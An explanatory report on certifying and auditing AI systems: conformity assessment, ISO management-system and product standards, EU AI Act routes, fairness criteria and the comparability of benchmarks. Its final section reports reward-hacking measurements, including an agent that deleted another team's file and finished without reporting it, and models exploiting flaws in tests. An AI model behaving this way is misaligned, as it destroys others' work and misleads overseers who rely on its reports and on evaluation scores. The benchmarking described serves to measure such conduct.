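# Certifying and Auditing Trustworthy AI: Standard Assessments, Checklists and Continuous Audit

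## What is checked when an AI system is certified as trustworthy?

In AI certification, an independent body examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, and states in writing that it meets published requirements. The practice is new for AI, but aerospace, nuclear power, food safety and medical devices have long had certification schemes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from a working group of academics, companies and auditors, lists organisations, their personnel, their systems and their products among the things that can be certified. Much of the confusion about "certified AI" arises because buyers readily mistake an organisation's certificate for a certificate for its product.

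AI certification is new. The main international standard for certifying organisations that work with AI appeared in December 2023, and the rules for the bodies that certify against it only in July 2025. In early 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit, interviewed experts from fields such as cybersecurity, aerospace and nuclear safety. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature in these sectors, because it builds on settled principles, standards and testing methods.

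Suppose a software company (the vendor) sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain is thinking of buying it. The chain wants to know whether the tool picks out good candidates, treats women and older people fairly, and will still do both next year. The applicants want to know this too, but they can't inspect the tool.

### First, second and third parties

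Certification is a form of conformity assessment, which the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2020), defines in its vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a claim. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, and it can be detailed ("the tool gives identical applications identical ranks") or general ("the vendor identifies risks to applicants").

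ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. An assessment of the ranking tool is first-party if the vendor's own engineers carry it out, or if the vendor hires a consultant who works under its control. It is second-party if the supermarket chain sends its own expert, because the chain has a user's interest in the result. It is third-party if the assessor is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest. A certifier can meet this definition even if the vendor pays for the assessment, and in practice the vendor is usually the certifier's client.

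An audit is one way to carry out an assessment. The auditor gathers evidence and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements set in advance. Any of the three parties can do it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the trade-off between internal and external audits. Internal audits help developers find and fix faults early, but outsiders place little trust in them, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External audits are more credible, but one done after deployment may find a harm that has already spread.

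The final statement that a tool meets the requirements is called a declaration, often a self-declaration, if the vendor makes it, and certification if a third party does. The vocabulary has no word for a statement by a second party. Accreditation is one level higher. An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not certify the ranking tool. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the two main European standards organisations, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system.

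A certificate also has to be maintained through surveillance, which is the repetition of assessment activities to keep the statement of conformity valid. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer meets the requirements. ISO cautions that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

### Certifying the organisation

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) sets out the requirements for such a system in organisations that provide or use AI.

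The vendor first decides which activities and AI systems the management system covers. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The vendor then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable and assesses the ranking tool against them, considering what could go wrong for the company, individuals and society, and how likely it is. For each risk that needs treatment, it chooses controls (measures that change the risk) and compares them with the reference list in the standard's Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each control. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The vendor also needs a documented process for assessing how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. It then carries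 out internal audits, management reviews and corrective action.

The vendor makes almost every judgement in this sequence about what is good enough. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a ranking tool and no maximum gap between groups of applicants. A vendor could set a lax criterion, document it properly, get its managers' approval and still have a working management system. The vendor is somewhat constrained because its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which presumably include anti-discrimination law. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group noticed the gap in early drafts of such standards, some of which deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" AI open. The group argued that governments should fill the gap because standards committees lack the legitimacy to decide what a society wants from AI.

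Omitting thresholds is defensible because ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, and no single threshold would suit them all. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to separate standards for each sector. That seems right, but until its sector has such a standard, the supermarket chain cannot learn what it most wants to know from the certificate.

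### The three-year cycle and the rules for certifiers

Certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The sequence below follows *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American accreditation body.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the vendor's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they go on site and use interviews, observation and records to check whether the vendor operates the system it has described. They tie each failing, or nonconformity, to a specific requirement and to evidence, but they may not suggest what caused it or how to fix it. Other people at the certification body then decide whether to certify, after confirming that the vendor has corrected every major nonconformity and has a plan for the minor ones. If the body cannot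 verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first time within twelve months. In the third year, they carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Each report includes a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample of the available information.

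Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients paid for the next audit and to reduce the risk of misuse. The association of European accreditation bodies ruled against this in March 2026. According to European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026), the certificate must show the date the three-year cycle ends, though it may also mention the yearly audits as a condition. A buyer therefore can't tell from the expiry date alone when an auditor last visited.

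For AI management systems, ISO (2025) added a second set of rules in ISO/IEC 42006, several of which protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It also may not outsource the work.

Other rules concern competence. Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. Each also needs recent auditing experience, either ten audit days or three management-system audits within five years. Team leaders need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, audits of information-security management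 can count instead. A year of AI-related work is a reasonable minimum for someone checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but it would be limited experience for someone judging a model.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until they agree on access.

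The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

That notice should be taken literally. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an independent auditor, on a sample of evidence, that it runs a management system of the required kind. The certificate does not certify that the ranking tool is accurate, treats groups of applicants fairly, resists manipulation or complies with employment law. The IAS summary describes such an audit as "not a legal compliance audit". It lists interviews, observation and the review of documents and records as methods for gathering evidence. It does not list running the model, though auditors may use methods beyond those listed.

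### Certifying the system itself

For a product certificate, the certifier examines a particular product and attests that it has stated properties. Many buyers assume they are already getting this assurance. For the ranking tool, the certifier might attest that a named version gives stable ranks when an applicant rewords a sentence, and that its error on a described set of test data stays below a stated figure. ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for product certifiers, and CEN-CENELEC identifies it as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. ISO notes that a product certifier may accept an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence and so avoid repeating tests.

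The buyer learns more from a claim about a particular system, but the claim goes out of date sooner because vendors update models often. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want each standard to specify which changes require a formal reassessment. Without such a rule, a vendor could replace its model and keep showing customers the old version's certificate. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input, so they redefine reproducibility to mean that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even if the outputs differ.

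### The two routes in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law partly determines who assesses an AI system. The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with systems used in areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements.

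Article 43 of the Act sets out two main assessment routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act. This is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration. Under the other route, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.

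Notified bodies have a smaller role than many summaries suggest. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, providers assess their own systems through internal control. Biometrics, such as facial recognition, is the exception on that list. Its providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission; otherwise they need a notified body. AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product, which often does involve a notified body. Verma and colleagues include hiring tools among the systems that notified bodies evaluate before deployment, but Article 43 does not support this. The vendor could put a CE mark on the ranking tool after assessing it internally, without any outside review.

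The choice of assessment criteria therefore matters, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply them. Bisconti and Galisai describe how these standards are made. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request naming the legal provisions that need support. A joint committee drafts the text, including a "Z annex" that maps each requirement to a provision of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote. The standard has legal effect only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The provider must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify a method of its own in detail.

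CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard on 13 March 2026, and national bodies had until September to adopt it, but a European Standard is not automatically a harmonised one. The European edition of ISO (2023) reproduces the international text without modification, and its contents list includes no Z annex linking it to the AI Act. On that basis, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the vendor no presumption of conformity, though it may be useful as preparation. The joint committee drafted a separate standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. This draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

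The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". So as of December 2026, the vendor can sell its ranking tool in the EU without having completed either route. When the duties begin, they will include post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system already in use.

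### Protocols, checklists and three separate properties

Two assessors with the same accreditation can work very differently, and the debate about AI audits has few settled terms for the difference. A standardised assessment protocol is a fixed method that specifies what to examine, what evidence counts, how to measure it, what result passes and who may judge. ISO's nearest term is "conformity assessment scheme". A static checklist is a list of items to confirm, written in advance and not revised in light of what the assessment or later use reveals. For example, a checklist item might be "Has the vendor tested the tool for bias?", whereas a protocol would specify which applications to test, which groups to compare, which calculation to use and how large a difference fails.

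Audits vary in three independent ways, although people often confuse "standardised" with "checklist" and "continuous" with "thorough". An audit can be standardised, with a method that is fixed across cases, or ad hoc. Its list of concerns can be closed, or open if the auditor can pursue problems that nobody wrote down beforehand. And it can happen once, at set dates (a periodic audit) or continuously, which in practice means that software checks the running system against set criteria in near real time and reports deviations to an auditor.

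| Assessment | Method | List of concerns | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification of the vendor | Standardised | Partly open | Periodic |
| The supermarket chain's own yes-or-no questionnaire before purchase | Ad hoc | Closed | Once |
| ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending | Ad hoc | Open | Once |
| Software that compares the tool's results for men and women after every batch | Standardised | Closed | Continuous |

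The first row holds even though auditors work to requirements fixed in advance, because those requirements can be general. ISO's definition of inspection allows an examiner to use professional judgement to decide whether something meets general requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify risks but does not fix which ones, and ISO notes that the controls in Annex A are not exhaustive and that an organisation may need others. Suppose the vendor receives complaints from applicants who took several years off to care for a relative and who keep being ranked at the bottom. Even if nobody has listed career breaks as a risk, the vendor's risk process should pick the problem up, and an auditor who finds the complaints unanswered has grounds for recording a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back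 to the part of the management system responsible.

The software in the last row may run a thousand times a year. After every batch of applications, it calculates the shares of men and women that the tool has placed in the top tenth, and it alerts an auditor when the gap passes a limit. It would detect a sudden change in the treatment of women within hours. It would never detect the effect on the carers, however often it ran, because it was not set up to record career breaks.

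A list of checks can also be more or less open to change. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards should require libraries of stress tests, which simulate realistic threats, and require periodic updates to them as new ways of attacking AI systems appear. Such a list is fixed between updates, but someone is responsible for updating it.

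## How does a standard assessment turn a principle into a verdict?

Before an auditor can test whether the ranking tool is "fair", someone must decide what fairness requires of it. A standard assessment derives from a principle a criterion that the system must meet. The assessor then needs an indicator of whether the system meets it, evidence for that indicator, a threshold and a rule for reaching a verdict. Every step involves a choice about whose interests count and how much, which measurement alone cannot settle.

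### Fairness in the ranking tool, step by step

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes fairness as the absence of unjustified disadvantage for individuals. "Unjustified" is already a moral term. Few people would object if a hiring tool ranked applicants without a forklift licence lower for a forklift job, but people would disagree about ranking applicants lower because they had spent three years caring for a parent.

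A criterion narrows the principle to particular people and a particular disadvantage. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of criteria for a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools. The criteria compare outcomes by race or ethnicity, by gender and by combinations of the two. They don't compare outcomes by age, so a tool that gave lower scores to everyone over fifty could still meet the numerical criteria, although the vendor must disclose which groups it left out. The criteria also compare how often each group succeeds, when an auditor could instead compare how often the tool overlooks good candidates in each group. A tool can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

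The indicator depends on the definition of success. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and success means a place in the top 100. If 66 men and 34 women get one, the selection rates are 11% and 8.5%. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.77. If success instead means a place in the top 300, and 186 men and 114 women get one, the ratio rises to 0.92, although the ranking is the same. Lam and colleagues therefore require the vendor to justify both its definition of a positive outcome and its cut-off.

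The vendor can use records of real applicants as evidence or, if it has too few, test data. Lam and colleagues want the data to span no more than a year before the analysis. If the vendor inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity, it must carry the error from those guesses through to the ratio. It may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample if it explains why and reports the group's size and selection rate.

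They also require a test of statistical significance. In the example with the top 100, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the tool treated men and women alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would arise less than once in ten thousand. When data are scarce, an auditor gives the benefit of the doubt to the vendor by acting only on significant gaps, or to the applicants by acting on the ratio alone.

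The threshold in these criteria is 0.8. If the ratio is lower, the vendor must justify the disadvantage, but the tool does not automatically fail. Poretschkin and colleagues give a clearer example of how a threshold depends on a judgement about harm. The BLEU score rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The ten extra points reflect the view that errors in medical letters matter more.

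The final step is to combine the results. Lam and colleagues require a system to meet every criterion, so excellent accuracy cannot make up for a missing bias analysis. Other schemes let the assessor weigh strengths against weaknesses. Even when a system must meet every criterion, the auditor has to decide whether the vendor's justification for a ratio of 0.77 is good enough.

### The criterion audit

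Lam and colleagues designed their criteria for what they call a criterion audit, in which an independent outsider determines whether a system complies with a law or standard. They modelled it on financial auditing, where a company prepares its own accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement. Their proposal requires public, standardised criteria and auditors who have standardised training and accreditation and publish at least part of their results.

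The auditor first learns how the tool works and what testing the vendor has done. The vendor submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation. The published report lists which criteria the tool met and gives the overall outcome and a formal opinion. A certificate then records the result.

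The assessment for the New York law has eight criteria on calculating group differences, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The last six go beyond what the law literally requires, and an example shows why they are included. A vendor's risk assessment might reveal that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor reviewing it should tell the colleague checking the impact ratio, who can then ask whether the vendor's definition of success reflects this behavior. An auditor who saw only the numbers would have no reason to define success as appearing in the top 100 results rather than the top 300.

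In this kind of audit, the vendor runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues accept that an auditor who tested the model directly might be less likely to rubber-stamp it. They still favour verification because it is more efficient and because auditors who run their own tests may not judge them objectively. The efficiency argument seems stronger, since a second auditor could review the first one's tests. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has performed such audits since 2022, and they disclose a business interest in wider auditing.

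They also point to a gap in the final step. Financial auditors choose among four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot give one. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, so readers may not know what to do with a "pass".

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

A criterion audit depends on a law or standard that sets out roughly what matters. The Fraunhofer catalogue gives developers and assessors a procedure for working out specific criteria themselves. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It deals with risks specific to machine learning and leaves out issues such as general code quality.

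The assessor first writes an AI profile, which describes the application and defines the boundary between it and any larger system. In a self-driving car, for example, the boundary would include the pedestrian detector and the software that checks its outputs, but exclude the route planner. The assessor then carries out a protection requirements analysis for each dimension, estimating how much harm a failure could do and whether that dimension needs a closer look.

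Each dimension has one or more risk areas. Fairness has two, one for discrimination that the application learns during development and one for problems caused by later changes in conditions or user behaviour. For each area, the developer or assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives (measurable ones where possible) and chooses criteria for meeting them. The documentation must then list the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. The assessor uses this documentation to judge each risk area, then the dimension, and finally the application.

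The last judgement is about trade-offs between dimensions. For instance, publishing all of a model's settings makes it more transparent but may help attackers, so an assessor has to decide how much security risk to accept in exchange for transparency.

The catalogue lists established metrics but does not prescribe one metric and threshold for everyone. Poretschkin and colleagues say that fairness has so many definitions that users must choose case by case. The catalogue standardises the topics and the form of the documentation, but its users still decide how to measure fairness and what result passes.

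### A trial on an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried the catalogue on a real system. They chose the emotion recognition software in RIOT, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer that shows a film about a riot and changes the plot according to the viewer's expression. A webcam photographs the viewer at intervals, and a neural network from EmoPy, an open-source toolkit, classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The code was public, the developers had written about their design, and emotion recognition is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.

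The developers had stopped working on the system years earlier, although the lead developer answered questions. The team collected code, articles and videos and treated them as the system's documentation. Nobody had disclosed the exact model used in the installation, so the team assumed it was an unaltered EmoPy network with 15,640 trainable parameters. The team limited the assessment to the software that receives a centred webcam image and returns an emotion.

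The protection requirements analysis produced these ratings:

| Dimension | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | Handles pictures of faces and ties its output to how a person behaves, though the effect on people's rights is small |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | Affects the viewer's perception while the film is running |
| Transparency | Low | A lack of it has little effect on safety or usefulness |
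| Reliability | Medium | Errors spoil the experience but do no major harm |
| Safety and security | Low | A malfunction would cause no injury or significant financial loss |
| Data protection | Medium | Uses live facial images, which the team considered not particularly sensitive |

The team then examined reliability and fairness in detail. On reliability, it found that the system performed well enough for its purpose but lacked complete documentation and robustness tests. It judged that the system could be certified if both were improved. The evidence of performance came from the developers' published results on two sets of face images, one of which contained no calm faces. The level of performance required also depended heavily on the setting, since a wrong classification here only changes the course of a film.

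The team judged the system not certifiable on fairness without significant further improvements. The documentation defined neither target groups nor a metric for comparing them. A shorter workshop version, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald's *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025), adds that the team therefore did not select or apply any quantitative fairness metric. So the trial did not establish whether the network misreads some people's faces more often than others'. The team could have chosen the groups and the metric itself, but that would have meant making the developers' value judgements for them. Reliability was easier to assess because the task already defined success as giving the correct label.

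The questionnaire revealed real gaps, and its detail made the team less likely to overlook something important. The team also found it slow, though they don't report how many hours it took. Some questions were nearly identical, questions about data were scattered across sections, and the catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer them. It relies on documents and never requires the assessor to examine the code directly. A company with trade secrets might welcome this, but an assessor could miss a mismatch between the documents and the program.

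One alternative, a catalogue from the certifier TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, offers more technical guidance, but its publishers have not released it in full. Another, from public audit offices in five European countries, groups questions by topic and has less repetition, but the team thought it would require more expertise.

The trial provides only limited evidence about the catalogue. In an ordinary certification, the developers would have filled gaps and resubmitted, but this system could only pass or fail as it stood. Because only one team assessed one system, the trial also could not show whether other assessors would agree.

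Know Center, the Austrian institute where Waxnegger and Kowald work, now offers a seal that specifies far less. Its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) has seven broad groups of criteria. The fairness criterion requires a "sound understanding of bias and fairness" in the data and the application, with no published metric or threshold. Know Center assesses the system during research or prototyping and has discretion over the award. The holder then monitors itself at set intervals, and the seal lasts 24 months. Know Center's discretion lets it adapt its judgement to each case, but outsiders cannot retrace how it got from principle to verdict.

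### The Swiss scheme

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a certification scheme meant to supply the technical methods that laws and standards don't specify. They developed it at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which can be processes, documents or technical tests. The version in the paper has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance.

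One objective, for example, is that the applicant should define performance metrics. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each main task, justifies the choice, and states the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. The applicant also makes the first assessment of the system's risk level, which the certifier verifies. So the certifier has plenty to check, but the applicant proposes much of the standard the system is judged against.

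The team identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods. It selected 35 metrics and 50 methods for practical testing, considering their relevance, running time and required computing resources. The reliability methods cover ordinary inputs, inputs with larger disturbances and inputs from outside the conditions the developers designed the system for.

Two ordinary development tools keep the assessment up to date. The team put every objective into Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and linked each one to its means of compliance, life-cycle phase, risk level and approval status. A certifier can copy the Jira project for each client. The team also built an automated pipeline that monitors the model's source code and dataset. When either changes, the pipeline retrains the model, runs the tests and stores the results with the corresponding version.

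If the ranking tool's vendor used this pipeline, it would test each new model instead of reusing the old model's results. A change in the applicants would not trigger new tests until someone updated the dataset, so the scheme relies on monitoring after deployment to detect such changes.

The team tried the workflow on software that classifies skin lesions and on software that detects vehicles on construction sites. It plans to add fairness in a later version, and notes that the field has no universally accepted fairness metrics. The scheme has 65 means of compliance for 62 human oversight objectives, compared with 105 for 36 reliability objectives. This difference fits the team's observation that there is a lack of established technical methods for matters that depend on human interaction.

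### Criteria about process and criteria about outcomes

Some criteria concern process, such as "the vendor tests for bias before each release", and others concern outcomes, such as "the impact ratio is at least 0.8". Meeting the process criterion doesn't guarantee an unbiased tool, even when the vendor is careful, and a careless vendor can meet the outcome criterion by luck.

In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin writes that process tests assume that good processes lead to good AI applications. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), a Fraunhofer study sponsored by Microsoft, examined an early draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and concluded that assuring the AI system itself takes more detailed technical requirements and assessment procedures.

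Process criteria are still useful because they can cover concerns that have no good metric. They can also give a buyer some indication of how the vendor will handle the next version, whereas an outcome measurement describes one version on one set of data.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, grade process and outcome separately. Their assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to affected people, collects data, code and documents, and rates each topic on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One topic is whether the system fits the way an organisation works. Here the process is "lagging" if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system on every relevant dimension.

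The assessor then gives the whole system one of four verdicts. The lowest means that the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system, like a financial auditor's disclaimer. The other three mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or also meets best practice. Giving all topics equal weight is also a value judgement, because a weakness in workflow then counts as much as one in testing.

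Kim and colleagues piloted the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts about the method. They describe the results as early evidence and do not claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes. Testing that would require following many systems over several years.

### Reproducible measurements

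Outcome criteria need measurements that another assessor can repeat. Bisconti and Galisai redefine reproducibility as the stability of measured properties and describe how a laboratory could test for it. The laboratory would fix the software versions and random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in controlled ways that resemble real use and record how much the results change.

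The laboratory would report confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, along with variation between runs and between hardware set-ups. The provider could be required to supply a ready-made test environment so that third parties can rerun the tests.

Suppose the ranking tool's impact ratio is 0.84 at baseline and stays between 0.82 and 0.86 when the laboratory rewords the applications. Individual applicants may move up or down, but the ratio stays above the 0.8 threshold. If it ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, whether the tool passed would depend on which run the auditor used. A standard therefore needs a limit on acceptable variation as well as a threshold.

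Someone must also choose which variations to test, such as rewording sentences or adding a career break. A stable tool can still be unfair, since one with an impact ratio of 0.5 on every run would be perfectly reproducible.

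## Do standard assessments make AI systems comparable?

Suppose a second vendor offers the supermarket chain a rival ranking tool. Each vendor has hired an independent assessor to measure what share of applicants keep roughly the same rank after their applications are reworded. The first tool scores 94% and the second 89%. The chain can use these figures to choose between the tools only if the two assessors measured the same thing in the same way.

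Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a robustness claim must specify the object under assessment, the behaviour that matters, the test conditions and the criterion for an acceptable result.

The two assessors could differ on any of these. One might test only the language model inside the tool, while the other tests the whole product, including the software that extracts text from uploaded CVs. "Roughly the same rank" could mean within five places or within fifty. Swapping a few words for synonyms is a milder test than rewriting the whole application, and a tool that handles synonyms may still fail on spelling mistakes. If the reports show only that both tools passed, the chain also needs to know the pass mark. Owotogbe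 and colleagues find that published robustness tests differ in all these ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

Assessments that use the same metric may still not be comparable. The first tool's impact ratio depended on where the vendor set the cut-off for success, and auditors applying the single metric set by New York City law can get different results for similar reasons. When an assessment relies on human judgement, comparability also requires two assessors with the same evidence to reach the same result.

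### What buyers, regulators and vendors hope to gain

Buyers hope standard assessments will let them compare AI systems with less time and expertise. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 practitioners a prototype label for AI models, styled on the EU's energy labels, that summarises how well a model predicts and how many resources it uses. One practitioner compared it to shopping for a washing machine. Another said it "helps me to land on a decision immediately". Several thought managers and customers without technical training would benefit most. However, 15 of the 16 already had practical experience with AI, and all had volunteered for a study about labels, so the interviews mostly record what experts think would help non-experts.

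Regulators could share audit work if they used common criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, by Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), cites medical devices, where authorities rely on a single audit programme that gives them full access to the audited systems. Without common criteria, each authority would have to repeat the audit or accept one it could not interpret.

A vendor with a good product wants to prove it. Any vendor can write "rigorously tested" on its website, so the phrase doesn't set careful vendors apart. Economists use the term "signal" for a costly or verifiable action that reveals hidden quality. A certificate works as a signal only if it is harder for a bad vendor to get than for a good one.

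### One test for twenty models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, is a good example of a common protocol. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which here means that an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios, ran 20 models through them, and published the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

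*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other end, Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since the models faced the same scenarios under the same definition of cheating, a gap this large almost certainly reflects a difference between the models. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is much less informative because a few runs could account for it.

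The tracker is meant to help developers establish shared safety standards and help businesses judge the risk of deploying a model, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It only partly helps businesses judge that risk. A business can see that one model cheats less than another, but it still has to decide whether 8.0% is acceptable. The average also weights every scenario equally, although a company with shared storage might care far more about deleted files than about other shortcuts. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which protects the comparison but prevents buyers from checking how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

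Combining these rates with another organisation's can easily mislead readers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. These figures come from cybersecurity tasks in which a model searches for a hidden "flag". AISI counts any action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly banned and that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Gray Swan used other tasks and its own definition. OpenAI's models may well have improved in the few generations between AISI's 12.6% and Gray Swan's 0.8%, but the two figures can't show by how much.

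For a similar reason, the US standards agency NIST warns that its own counts of cheating are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. It drew the counts from old test data, in which the models and the number of runs varied between benchmarks.

Cheating can also spoil comparisons of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have a skill when it has really exploited a flaw in the test. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in what they can do.

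### How the scoring rule changes the result

A protocol also has to specify how to turn answers into a score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times.

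The usual score is single-try accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. The five best models scored between 96% and 98%. The stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

A single wrong answer can lower the stricter score far more than it lowers single-try accuracy. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. To calculate the stricter score, the researchers consider every way of drawing four of the six answers to each question. For the question with the wrong answer, only 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid it, so the family's score is 5/15, or 33%.

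The stricter rule also separates models that score almost the same under the usual one. The top five were within about two points of each other on single tries, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found gaps of 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points between the stricter score and the probability of at least one correct answer in 16 tries.

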